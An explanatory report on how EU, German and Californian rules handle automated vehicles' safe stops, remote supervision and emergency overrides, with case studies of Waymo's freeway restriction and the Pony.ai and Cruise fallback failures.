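The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), in force since 24 March 2026, added rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself within a defined area. It also prepared for lifting the limit on sales of such cars, which was 1,500 registrations of each type a year. It did not change the definition of a minimal risk condition.

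A car parking itself may not exceed 30 km/h. At that speed, braking at 4 m/s² stops it in about 9 metres. If it detects damage or misuse, it must go directly to the minimal risk condition. If it only appears to have left its permitted area, for example after a brief positioning error, it may continue once it has confirmed its position. Stopping at once is a sensible default in a car park because the vehicles behind are also slow, but it would be a poor default at 130 km/h.

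## Germany's technical supervisor and the limits of remote control

Germany regulated driverless vehicles before the EU did. Its Act on Autonomous Driving took effect on 28 July 2021 and added sections 1d to 1l to the Road Traffic Act (Gesetze im Internet, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909). An ordinance with the detailed requirements followed a year later (Gesetze im Internet, *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung*, 2022). Under these rules, a moving car must bring itself to a safe stop when someone switches off its automation remotely, a case that troubled the UN regulation's drafters.

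The act calls the end state a *risikominimaler Zustand*, or risk-minimising state (the Library of Congress (2021) translates it as "minimal risk state"). The vehicle stops in the safest possible place and switches on its hazard lights, to give its passengers and everyone else the greatest possible safety in the traffic conditions at the time. Unlike SAE's definition, this one covers how safe the stopping place is. But it doesn't specify whether "possible" allows for a failure of the automation itself. Smith's example of a car that has hit a deer and has dead sensors and a clear shoulder beside it would be as hard to classify in Germany as under J3016.

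After a defect, the ordinance also limits the vehicle to walking pace once it has braked. Driving that slowly to a lay-by is tolerable in a side street, but on a fast road stopping sooner might be safer.

### What the supervisor may do

The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists "No driver" and "No remote driving" among the principles of the 2021 law. The law replaces the driver with a *technical supervisor*, a person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres but does not steer it. The vehicle has to manage the driving without the supervisor watching it continuously.

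Suppose a delivery van blocks a shuttle's lane, and the only way past is across a solid line. The shuttle may not break traffic law on its own initiative, so it enters the risk-minimising state, proposes a route around the van and sends the supervisor data on the situation. The supervisor approves the manoeuvre if the data are good enough to judge it and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. The shuttle then steers itself, so this is remote assistance in SAE's terms. For some other problems, the supervisor can specify a manoeuvre instead of approving one the vehicle proposed.

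The vehicle must check any manoeuvre that the supervisor specifies. If carrying it out would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse and stay stopped, or stop if it is still moving. But it may not refuse a stop. The supervisor or a passenger can deactivate the vehicle at any time, and it must then put itself into the risk-minimising state, though it still determines where and how to stop.

The supervisor must also deactivate the vehicle without delay when the vehicle signals that this is necessary. This duty adds little, since the act already requires a vehicle to stop by itself when it detects a serious fault or reaches the limits of its system. The duty does not cover faults that the vehicle hasn't detected. A supervisor who happened to notice such a fault could respond, but the act does not require anyone to watch for one.

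Once the vehicle has stopped, the supervisor must immediately contact the passengers, and must investigate why it stopped before allowing it to continue. A vehicle without a steering wheel and pedals can leave the risk-minimising state only if the supervisor initiates it. If a defect caused the stop, a person has to drive the vehicle manually until it is repaired. The ordinance allows manual control from outside the vehicle only at walking pace and from no more than 6 metres away, so a supervisor in a distant control room can't drive a stopped vehicle out of the way.

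If the stopped vehicle endangers the safety or flow of traffic, somebody must remove it from the road immediately, and the supervisor afterwards uses the recorded data to investigate.

### A person or a company

Under the ordinance, the supervisor must have a degree or a state technician's qualification in a field such as mechanical or electrical engineering, training from the manufacturer, and a suitable driving licence. More than three penalty points on the driving record disqualify a candidate. The supervisor may delegate work to people with at least three years' experience in the vehicle or traffic sector. These people must retrain every year and pass a practical test with simulated malfunctions.

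The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts the main duty on an organisation instead. When no one on board is responsible for the vehicle, the Act provides for a licensed operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. The German supervisor, by contrast, mostly reacts to what the vehicle reports.

Bitkom, the German digital industry association, proposes in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that companies as well as individuals be allowed to serve as technical supervisor, with the company assigning the tasks to its staff. Bitkom argues that this would make larger fleets practical. It is easier to hold a named engineer accountable for one bad decision, but the company decides how many people are on shift.

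### Remote driving under separate rules

Germany has since also allowed remote driving, under an ordinance titled *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025). It took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires at the end of November 2030. According to heise online's *Remote-controlled cars allowed to drive on public roads*, the ordinance will let a Berlin car-sharing service deliver rental cars to customers' doors.

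Here the person controlling the vehicle remotely is legally its driver. Remote drivers must be at least 21, have held a licence for three years and work for the vehicle's keeper, the person or company responsible for it. They may drive only one vehicle at a time, in an approved area, at no more than 80 km/h, from a fixed control station in Germany.

The ordinance also limits the connection's total delay, or *latency*, to 0.2 seconds unless the vehicle slows down. This total is the time an image takes to get from the vehicle's camera to the remote driver's screen plus the time a command takes to reach the vehicle's brakes or steering.

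At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), a vehicle travels 3.5 metres during a delay of 0.25 seconds. If a child steps into the road, the car covers part of that distance before the remote driver can see the child, and the rest after the driver has pressed the brake. If the driver takes one second to react, the car travels another 13.9 metres, so the delay adds a quarter to the distance covered before braking starts.

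A slower speed can compensate for this. When latency rises above 0.2 seconds, the control station must calculate a new maximum speed at which the car would travel no farther during the longer delay than it did before:

new speed = current speed × 0.2 / latency in seconds

With a latency of 0.25 seconds, a car at 50 km/h must slow to 40 km/h. If the latency hasn't improved by then, the calculation repeats from the lower speed, giving 32 km/h and then about 26 km/h. A latency of one second would slow the car from 50 to 10 km/h in one step.

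A lost connection amounts to an unlimited delay, for which the formula gives a speed of zero, but the remote driver can no longer stop the car. The vehicle therefore has to detect the loss of any connection essential for remote driving and reach a risk-minimising state by itself, without endangering other road users. It must do the same if somebody gains unauthorised access to the connection, if the remote driver leaves the control station, or if an inattentive remote driver ignores a warning. Passengers and the remote driver each have an emergency stop switch that also puts the vehicle into this state.

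The function that stops the car can be much simpler than an ADS, because the ordinance accepts a lower level of automation for it. This keeps remote driving affordable, but a simple function may not be able to find a good place to stop. It might also brake without accounting for the traffic behind, the danger Brettin and colleagues describe. The requirement not to endanger others rules out such braking in principle, but the ordinance sets no braking limit for the stop.

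### What a distant person can notice

A remote driver watching a screen may understand the traffic less well than a person in the driver's seat, and this is harder to measure than latency. The ordinance therefore requires several precautions. For cars and vans, the screens must show at least 210 degrees of the forward view. The control station must also reproduce the sounds around the vehicle, display the vehicle's estimated stopping distance (including the effect of latency) and monitor whether the driver is paying attention. Training must cover workload, situational awareness and the sickness that screens can cause.

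Even with these precautions, the government treats the safety of remote driving as unproven. Every keeper must have independent researchers study how remote driving affects traffic and the remote drivers, and whether the ordinance's requirements make sense. Interim reports are due each year and a final report 36 months after the vehicle's registration, so the earliest final report should appear in December 2028. For now, the 0.2-second limit is best treated as a cautious assumption.

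A technical supervisor has a different problem, because a supervisor who hasn't been watching the vehicle knows nothing about its situation when it sends an alert. The 2021 law mostly avoids this by having the vehicle stop before it sends the alert. A quarter-second delay makes no difference to a stationary shuttle, and the supervisor can spend a minute looking at the camera images.

This doesn't work when the vehicle is moving and hasn't detected that something is wrong. If a supervisor took five seconds to look at the right screen, understand it and press the button, a car at 50 km/h would travel 69 metres. That is about 20 times as far as it would travel during a network delay of 0.25 seconds, so a faster network would barely help.

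A remote stop can also fail. The command may not arrive, or the fault that made the stop necessary may have damaged the radio too. If the technical supervisor were the only safeguard, the car would keep driving, so it needs to be able to reach a safe state on its own.

### Loss of contact as a reason to stop

The Road Traffic Act also requires a driverless vehicle to have a sufficiently stable and secure radio link to its supervisor, and to put itself into the risk-minimising state if the link breaks or someone gains unauthorised access to it.

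A remotely driven car plainly has to stop when it loses its connection, because it has lost its driver. The need is less obvious for a car that drives itself, since it can drive just as well as before. But no one at a distance can stop it or help it, and the German rule lets it drive only while someone can. Without that rule, a supervisor could stop the car only while the connection lasted, and anyone who jammed the signal could put the car beyond the company's control. The rule makes a jammed car stop, which could also be what the attacker wants but is usually less dangerous.

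The drawback is that a network fault stops the vehicle. The industry objected to this before the law existed. Bitkom's *Gesetz zum autonomen Fahren & Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2021) criticised both the stop on loss of the radio link and the requirement that the supervisor be able to deactivate the vehicle at any time.

In its 2026 paper, Bitkom argues that short connection interruptions happen regularly, such as when a vehicle switches networks, and that even robust systems can't prevent all of them. Yet a keeper who wants approval for an operating area must show that deactivation is possible there "at any time". If this is no longer assured, the authority must revoke the approval, and a legal challenge does not suspend the revocation. Bitkom wants the law to treat the requirement as met if the system remains capable throughout and has suitable backups and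 fallbacks.

Bitkom represents companies that would benefit from a looser rule, but it has a point, because the act doesn't specify how long an interruption must last before the link counts as broken. Suppose that each of 100 shuttles loses its connection for three seconds once an hour during a 12-hour day. If every interruption counted, the fleet would make 1,200 unnecessary stops a day. If the law allowed gaps of up to 10 seconds, the fleet would make none, and a shuttle at 50 km/h could travel at most 139 metres out of contact before it had to begin stopping. A time limit like this seems better than Bitkom's wording, which doesn't set one either.

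Authorities could base the number on evidence. Keepers must record latency and bandwidth whenever a supervisor intervenes or something disrupts operation, and authorities can demand the data when they need it for their work. There may be little data so far. Bitkom reports that the move from testing to regular service has stalled in Germany, and test permits in practice still require a responsible person in the vehicle, who could deal with a lost connection.

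A time limit would not help in a long outage, when every vehicle in the affected area would stop at about the same time. Vehicles without a steering wheel could not leave until the supervisor reached them again or staff arrived. Once the network returned, the supervisor would have to investigate every stop, and such a sudden queue can overload remote staff, as happened in San Francisco.

Bitkom also objects to the duty to remove a stopped vehicle immediately, and wants Germany to apply that duty in line with the rules for conventional vehicles. This is reasonable for a single shuttle with a flat battery but less convincing for a fleet, because ordinary cars rarely break down together for the same reason.

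The choice of roads can prevent some of these stops. Germany approves each operating area separately, and the keeper has to prove that the supervisor can deactivate the vehicle anywhere in it. An authority could therefore refuse to approve a tunnel without mobile reception, or require the keeper to install a transmitter there before shuttles use it.

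## California's 2026 rules on stopping and clearing driverless cars

In Germany, almost every outside intervention goes through the technical supervisor, but California also gives powers to firefighters and police officers who find a driverless car in their way. The legislature passed AB 1777 in 2024 in response to concerns from public safety officials in San Francisco. The law requires companies to run an emergency telephone line and have remote staff who can hold a car still or move it, and it lets officials order a whole fleet out of an area. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) included these duties in a wider set of rules, which it adopted on 28 April 2026 after 20 months of drafts and comments. Article 3.7 covers testing, and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers operation after testing, including robotaxi services.

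### Who may order what, and how fast

| Who gives the order | What they can order | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| An emergency official, by telephone or through the vehicle's voice link | Hold one vehicle still, move it, or let the official move it | 30 seconds for the company to answer; none for carrying out the order |
| An emergency official, by geofencing message | The whole fleet must leave or avoid an area | Two minutes for the company to direct its fleet |
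| A police officer or firefighter, using an override system | Hold one vehicle still or move it | None, and only if the vehicle has such a system |
| The company's remote assistant | Fall back to a minimal risk condition (MRC), or stop in the current path | None |
| The DMV | Restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit | 30 days' notice for a deployment permit, or at once for an imminent hazard |

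The duties towards emergency officials took effect on 1 July 2026 and apply to driverless vehicles with a maximum loaded weight below 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). Heavier driverless trucks, which California allows for the first time, also need a hotline that is answered within 30 seconds, but their manufacturers do not have to certify that they will meet the two-minute limit.

Whoever answers the hotline must have "situational awareness" of the vehicle. The rules don't define this, but it presumably means at least knowing where the car is and seeing what is around it. Someone in a general call centre would first have to find the car. The 30-second limit applies only to answering the call, so a fire crew could get through at once and still be waiting ten minutes later for the car to move.

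Companies must tell the DMV how they decide the number of remote assistants on duty, but the rules set no minimum number per vehicle. That may work on an ordinary night, but the hotline could be slowest during an event like San Francisco's December 2025 blackout, when officials most need it.

In California, a remote assistant can prompt the automated driving system (ADS) to reach a minimal risk condition (MRC). The California DMV also requires that the assistant be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there without further action by the ADS. German supervisors do not have this second power.

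Stopping in the path is more likely to leave the car in a lane with moving traffic. But it is more predictable for a police officer who wants the car to stay where it is, and it makes sense if the remote assistant suspects that the ADS is at fault, since fallback relies on the same system. During a traffic stop, the assistant must not get the car moving again until an officer says so.

The DMV's announcement lists access to manual override systems among the highlights of the new rules, but the rules don't require vehicles to have an override. If a vehicle has one, police and firefighters must be able to use it to hold or move the vehicle, and the company must train them. One argument for leaving overrides optional is that an override that works for every firefighter in the state would be hard to keep from thieves.

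Emergency crews have no override, so they rely on the hotline and the First Responder Interaction Plan, which each company must publish and review every year. The plan explains how to approach the car, get passengers out, disconnect the power and clear the car from the road. It must also explain how to switch off the autonomous mode and confirm that it is off, which matters to a firefighter working in front of a silent electric car.

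### When the order is to leave

An emergency geofencing message identifies a place by its address, intersection or coordinates, and it applies for as long as the official specifies.

The order is to leave because stopped cars would be in the way. If ten robotaxis outside a burning building all reached an MRC, each would be stationary with its hazard lights on, and the fire engines would have to get around them, even though stopping may be safe for each car individually. The fleet therefore has to keep driving, which assumes that the ADS works and that there is a way out. A car hemmed in by fire hoses may have to stay where it is, and the official needs the hotline for such cases.

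In two minutes, a car moving at 25 miles per hour (40 km/h) travels 1.3 kilometres, so a robotaxi could enter the area well after the official sent the message. The two-minute limit applies only to sending the direction, and the rules set no time by which the area must be clear.

This is partly a result of the consultation. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, commenters objected that the draft wording went beyond what AB 1777 required. The DMV agreed and adopted the law's wording, under which a company "must issue direction" to its fleet.

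The California DMV described the duty more strongly when it announced the rules, saying that any vehicle inside the zone must exit, no others may enter, and violations may lead to restrictions or suspension. Both descriptions could be right, since the DMV can still act against a company whose cars don't follow the direction. But a fire chief who had read only the announcement might expect the street to be empty after two minutes, which the rules don't guarantee.

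An agency also has to notify the company before it can start sending these messages. The company then has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to supply the information the agency needs, so an agency can't start sending them on the day of a fire.

### What companies must explain about their own stops

California copies SAE's definition of an MRC almost word for word, so it also leaves open how safe the stopping place has to be. The DMV instead requires each applicant for a driverless testing permit to describe how its ADS reaches an MRC, and what failure mitigation strategy the vehicle uses if the ADS can't.

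To get a deployment permit, a company must describe how its vehicle stops safely after an ADS failure that endangers people, including how it moves a safe distance from the active lanes "to the extent practicable". A company could read this as requiring only Smith's attainable condition, which a poorly equipped car can meet by stopping in its lane. The DMV could reject a design that stops in its lane too often, but the wording doesn't require it to.

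The company must also explain what its staff do after a vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition, whether the vehicle got there by itself, a remote assistant triggered the stop or the network failed. This partly fills the gap Kröger and Brettin found in European and US federal rules, since the company must at least say who is responsible for what.

California is less strict than Germany about lost connections. Companies must monitor the link continuously over a redundant network and describe what the vehicle does if the link weakens or fails, but the rules don't require it to stop. This avoids the needless stops that Bitkom complains about, but if the DMV accepts the company's explanation, a car may keep driving while nobody can stop it remotely.

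Much depends on how closely the DMV examines these explanations. It requires a safety case, as the UN's new regulation does. After comments from companies and others, it clarified that companies could describe their evidence instead of submitting all of it, reasoning that the full evidence may be long and highly technical. The DMV can ask for more information and consult outside experts.

### From disengagements to immobilizations

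Under the 2018 rules, companies with testing permits filed a yearly report on *disengagements*, times when the autonomous mode switched off because of a failure or because a test driver took over for safety. The DMV has dropped these reports because it found they gave no meaningful insight into safety. The reports included precautionary and routine interventions, so the totals depended heavily on how cautious the test drivers were.

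Suppose two companies each drive 10,000 miles with equally good software. One records 50 disengagements because it tells its test drivers to take over whenever a cyclist wobbles, while the other tells them to wait and records five, so the more careful company appears ten times worse.

The reports were even less useful for fleets carrying the public, because companies with deployment permits didn't have to file them. According to the California State Assembly, when a driverless car got stuck in traffic, the DMV learned about it only from social media and the news.

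Commenters proposed counting *system failures* instead, meaning malfunctions that prevent the ADS from driving reliably. The DMV accepted this for vehicles with a test driver or a fallback-ready user, and a malfunction counts only if that person took over in response to it. The company still has to decide which takeovers were responses to a malfunction and which were precautions, so some of the old weakness remains. Companies must also report the miles they drive, and those with testing permits must report hard braking.

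For driverless vehicles, the new measure is immobilization, which covers cars stuck in a travel lane until a person retrieves them or drives them away. The report must state:

- the date, time and coordinates (to within about 11 metres), the road's speed limit and the vehicle's identification number;
- how many minutes the vehicle stood there before a person drove it;
- what the company tried first, such as remote assistance;
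- how the vehicle left the lane, for example towed away, driven by a remote driver, an employee or a first responder, or moved on a remote assistant's command;
- whether it was blocking an active emergency vehicle or a police or fire station;
- whether it was interfering with the scene of an active emergency;
- whether it had stopped on rail tracks;
- whether several of the company's vehicles were immobilized at the same time within 50 metres of each other, blocking a lane.

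These facts are close to the factors that Kröger and Brettin say determine whether a stop is acceptable. With the mileage figures, the DMV can also calculate how often a fleet's cars get stuck per mile driven.

An immobilization report does not have to include the cause, so the DMV would have to send a separate request to find out why a fleet keeps getting stuck. A system-failure report must identify the cause, with categories that include software, hardware, weather, construction and lost communication.

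The definition also leaves out some long stops. A robotaxi that blocks a lane for 40 minutes at a dark traffic signal and then drives on by itself apparently doesn't count as immobilized, because nobody had to retrieve or drive it. Many of the stops in the December 2025 blackout may have been like this. It is less clear whether a stop counts if a remote assistant gets the car moving again. The definition mentions only retrieval and human driving, but the report form lists a remote assistant's command as one way a vehicle may leave the lane. Two companies could interpret this differently, and the one with the narrower interpretation would report fewer immobilizations.

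After comments, the DMV revised other parts of the definition. It limited the term to vehicles operating without a driver and specified that a remote driver's intervention counts. The companies had also objected that the draft definitions of remote assistants and remote drivers didn't match industry standards, and the DMV aligned both with J3016. The distinction matters in practice because a remote driver needs a permit and three years with a licence, while a remote assistant needs only a valid licence and training. Despite objections, the DMV kept a rule that bars heavy driverless trucks from most roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, though it loosened the exceptions.

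Companies with driverless testing permits report immobilizations monthly, and those with deployment permits report quarterly, starting with the first full quarter after the rules took effect. The large commercial fleets, which drive the most, therefore report less often than the test fleets.

### Restrictions short of suspension

The DMV rarely used its older powers to suspend or revoke permits. According to the Assembly's paper, it acted against only two manufacturers. When Cruise's robotaxis repeatedly blocked streets in August 2023, the DMV had no lesser measure to impose, so it arranged for the company to halve its fleet voluntarily.

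The DMV can now order such a reduction. It can also limit the area, road types, weather or hours in which a fleet operates, or require a person on board. A company with a deployment permit normally gets 30 days' written notice.

The DMV can restrict a company's operations without notice if it finds an *imminent hazard*, an operating condition that presents "a substantial likelihood" of severe injury if operations continue until an investigation is complete. It therefore doesn't have to know the cause first. The company may request a hearing within five days, and the DMV must hold one within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in force during this time. To have it lifted, the company must submit data describing how it has dealt with the problem.

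The DMV also has new sources of evidence. Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance* when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent. The DMV may also question a company about credible reports from the public, including those on social media.

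A power to shut down a whole service is hard to use for a limited problem. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was providing over a million passenger trips a month in California by September 2025. Suspending its permit would have stopped all of them, including those on streets where nothing had gone wrong. The risk of milder measures is that a regulator might use one when a suspension is justified. They work best if the hazard occurs only in conditions the DMV can exclude. Limiting a fleet to certain roads wouldn't help much if its cars sometimes failed to see pedestrians.

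### Waymo's freeway restriction

The DMV used its new power against Waymo on 11 November 2026, over a problem that had begun in the spring. In April and May, Waymo cars in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area drove into freeway sections closed for construction. Waymo stopped using freeways in May and issued a recall covering 3,871 vehicles in June, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. The recalled cars kept driving on other streets until Waymo could update their software. Freeway trips resumed on 29 July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

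In November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The same week, another appeared to try to get past a California Highway Patrol *traffic break*, in which a patrol car slows all the traffic behind it. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV gave both incidents as reasons for its order. The DMV found an imminent hazard because Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into zones where people were working, even after the restrictions and corrective measures that followed similar incidents on 18 May. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* places the two November incidents on Route 101 and Interstate 280.

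The other kinds of stop deal poorly with this problem. A car that treats a closed lane as open has detected neither a fault nor the edge of its operational design domain, so nothing triggers its fallback. A remote assistant may not be watching, and a construction worker who calls the police has only seconds before the car arrives. Stopping might not help much, because the car would be standing in the work zone. Keeping the cars off freeways removes the hazard without anyone having to notice a mistake in time.

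The order was also narrow. It added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits, as MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported, but did not restrict driverless service on other streets. The DMV acted within days of the incidents, which would have been harder to justify if its only option had been a suspension.

Waymo then went further than the order required and paused freeway trips throughout the country, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California DMV has no authority. Freeways had been open to its cars in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. The same software presumably drives the cars in all five, so a defect that shows up on Route 101 could also endanger a road crew in Phoenix.

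The episode is less encouraging about how restrictions end. Waymo paused, issued a recall and updated its software, and its cars were back on freeways about ten weeks after the incidents of 18 May. Fifteen weeks later the DMV had to impose a new restriction, which it says will last until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. That restriction was still in force on 18 November 2026.

Such a demonstration is difficult when the failure is rare. Suppose a car wrongly enters one in every 10,000 construction zones it meets. If Waymo tested the unrepaired software on 1,000 zones, it would have about a 90% chance of seeing no errors. Yet in a fleet of 3,871 cars that each met one zone a day, a car would wrongly enter a zone every two or three days. Waymo would need to test about 30,000 zones without an error to show that the failure rate was probably lower than that.

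Waymo can collect some of this evidence without putting driverless cars back among road crews. *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company said it would continue freeway testing with trained specialists. If those specialists take over whenever a car heads for a closed lane, Waymo will need to record what the car would otherwise have done. The DMV will need those records too, since the rules no longer require companies to report purely precautionary takeovers.

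## Two cases in which fallback did harm: Pony.ai in 2021 and Cruise in 2023

The DMV used its older powers against two manufacturers, Pony.ai and Cruise. Waymo's cars entered construction zones because their software hadn't detected anything wrong. The Pony.ai and Cruise cars did respond to a problem, but their software had misidentified it, and the response did harm.

### Pony.ai: a shutdown at speed

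On 28 October 2021 a Pony.ai test car was driving in Fremont, California, in what NHTSA describes as driverless mode. A diagnostic check found an apparent error in the car's location and shut down the ADS. Less than two and a half seconds later, the car's momentum carried it into a street sign on the median. According to the California State Assembly, it also hit the road divider. Nobody was hurt.

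The location was in fact correct. Pony.ai's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022) traced the alarm to a rounding discrepancy. Computers store most fractions only approximately, so in a common format 0.1 plus 0.2 equals 0.30000000000000004. A program that compares this sum with 0.3 will treat the two as different, although in metres the difference would be much smaller than an atom. Pony.ai's check made this general kind of mistake and treated a harmless discrepancy as a real error.

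Once the ADS shut down, nothing was steering or braking the car, so it kept moving. The recall report doesn't give the car's speed, but at 40 km/h a car covers almost 28 metres in two and a half seconds. Braking at 4 m/s², the usual limit in the UN rules, would stop it from that speed in about 15 metres. A car doesn't need to know exactly where it is on a map to brake to a stop, so even a genuine location error would have been a poor reason to switch off the ADS while the car was moving.

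The report lists a shutdown in motion as the safety risk, but the remedy deals only with the false alarm. Pony.ai rewrote the faulty code the same evening and updated all three affected cars the next day, so that the check handles rounding errors correctly. The report describes no change to what happens when the check finds a mismatch, and mentions no failure mitigation strategy to brake the car once the ADS is off. Unless Pony.ai changed this elsewhere, another false alarm could have ended the same way.

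California suspended the company's driverless testing permit that December, Claims Journal (2022) reported. In February 2022, NHTSA told Pony.ai that it believed the software had a safety defect and asked the company to recall it. The agency called this recall the first of an automated driving system, according to Reuters' *Startup Pony.ai agrees to automated driving software recall* (2022).

### Cruise: the sequence of events

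Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors (GM), ran a robotaxi service in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car ran over a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over.

Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel into its dealings with regulators and one by the engineering firm Exponent into the crash. Neither is fully independent. Smith (2024) pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and GM, and that its report leaves out GM's internal discussions. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and the published version of its report has many redactions. Still, the timings below come largely from the car's recordings, and Cruise had no reason to invent the ones most damaging to it.

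In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the two reports into a single timeline, where time zero is the moment the Cruise car first touched the pedestrian.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps onto a crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The Cruise car and a Nissan in the next lane are accelerating towards her from a green light. |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's. |
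| −4.7 | She stops there because of oncoming traffic. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h without braking. The Cruise car is travelling at 28 km/h. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car detects something in its path and begins to brake and steer right. |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 30 km/h. |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
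| 1.78 | It stops. |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over, with her underneath. |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement. |
| About 5 | Remote assistants in Arizona connect to the car. |
| 5.8 | Differences in wheel rotation put the car into a fault state, and it starts to stop. |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest about 6 metres (20 feet) beyond its first stop, having reached 12 km/h. |

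Whether the car could have avoided the first impact is disputed. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have, since drivers take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. But it also calculated that the car would have missed the pedestrian if it had begun braking as she landed in its lane. Koopman adds that the car had more than doubled its speed while she was crossing that lane, and that it should have treated the Nissan's collision beside it as a sign of danger. Exponent doubted that reacting to that collision would have prevented the impact. This is hard to reconcile with its own calculation, because the Nissan's collision came two seconds before the last moment when braking would have prevented it.

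The second movement is much less contentious. Exponent accepts that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

### Why the car pulled over

According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), Cruise designed its software to make the car either leave the traffic lane or stay where it was after a collision, depending on what the car had hit, which part of the car was involved and how severe the impact seemed. In many cases the car would pull over, to reduce both danger and disruption.

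This makes sense if another driver scrapes the side of a robotaxi on a busy street. It also fits the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's preference for parking and the EU's rule on minimal risk manoeuvres after an accident. Cruise had another reason to keep its cars out of traffic, because the city had been complaining for months about stalled ones.

After a frontal collision like this one, the car should have made an emergency stop and stayed still. But the software classified the impact as a side collision, which it treated as less severe, and so selected an "outermost lane stop".

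The system determined where an impact had occurred by looking up the object's position just before contact. The pedestrian was lying so low and so close to the car that the bodywork hid most of her from the lidar sensors. They could detect only a raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the system placed her beside the car.

The car's failure to keep recognising her as a person made no difference at this point, because Cruise's software treated anything it hit that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian or cyclist. But the software did not have her position, and it did not establish it during the pullover. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the ADS detected them only briefly and never tracked them.

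The car first stopped in the outermost lane, so it had nowhere further to go. But a second error, a mislabelled lane edge in its map, led the software to determine that the car had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop. With a correct map, the car would apparently have stayed still despite misjudging the collision.

The car eventually stopped because its wheels were rotating unevenly, which looked like a fault and triggered another fallback. Cruise later told the DMV that the collision had triggered one minimal risk condition and that a second had followed with the pedestrian underneath. The car dragged her during the first fallback until the second, triggered for a reason unrelated to her presence, brought it to a stop. Without the second fallback, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres) in search of a place to stop. Even after that fallback began, Koopman notes,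 the car slowed gradually and took three seconds to come to rest.

The manoeuvre succeeded if judged only by its final state, because the car ended up stationary and stable. It would not have counted as a failed fallback under the UN reporting item that SAE International criticised in 2026.

### What the recall changed

Cruise recalled the collision-detection software on all 950 of its driverless systems in November 2023. The company stated that the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. The filings do not give the new criteria. The software may now be better at locating a person on the ground, or it may keep the car stationary in a wider range of cases. The first change would still rely on the car identifying what it has hit and where.

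Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles under the old software. If each of the 950 cars had driven 100 miles a day, the fleet would have had such a collision once every three and a half months to three years.

Cruise did not have this estimate the day after the crash, when its engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly called the crash an "edge case", and he and the chief operating officer decided to keep the cars running. The company paused its driverless fleet on 26 October, two days after California had suspended its permits.

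### What Cruise told regulators

Before Cruise briefed any regulator on 3 October, more than 100 of its employees had been told that the car had dragged the pedestrian. The company planned to show regulators a 45-second video that included the dragging, say nothing about it, and wait for questions.

At the NHTSA briefing, the video kept freezing, and the presenter paused it after the impact and didn't resume. Cruise sent the agency the complete video that afternoon. But its first two written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, although the instructions called for details of what happened after the crash.

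The DMV maintained that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff at the meeting remembered playing the full video, with interruptions, and an examination of the presenter's computer did not settle the question. Nobody disputes that Cruise failed to mention the dragging. The DMV learned about the second movement from another agency and received the complete video ten days after the meeting.

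Some Cruise employees recalled telling the DMV that the car had gone to a "minimal risk condition". Quinn Emanuel rightly gave this little weight, because no one could tell from the phrase that a person was under the car. If anything, it makes what happened sound like a routine safety measure.

San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials, however, saw the whole video without interruption and immediately asked why the car had started moving again. Journalists saw only a clip that ended before the Cruise car touched the pedestrian. Cruise's communications staff also kept telling them that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, hours after senior members of the team knew otherwise.

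Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that the evidence established that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It interviewed Cruise's employees and contractors, but not the regulators.

### Suspension, penalties and the end of the service

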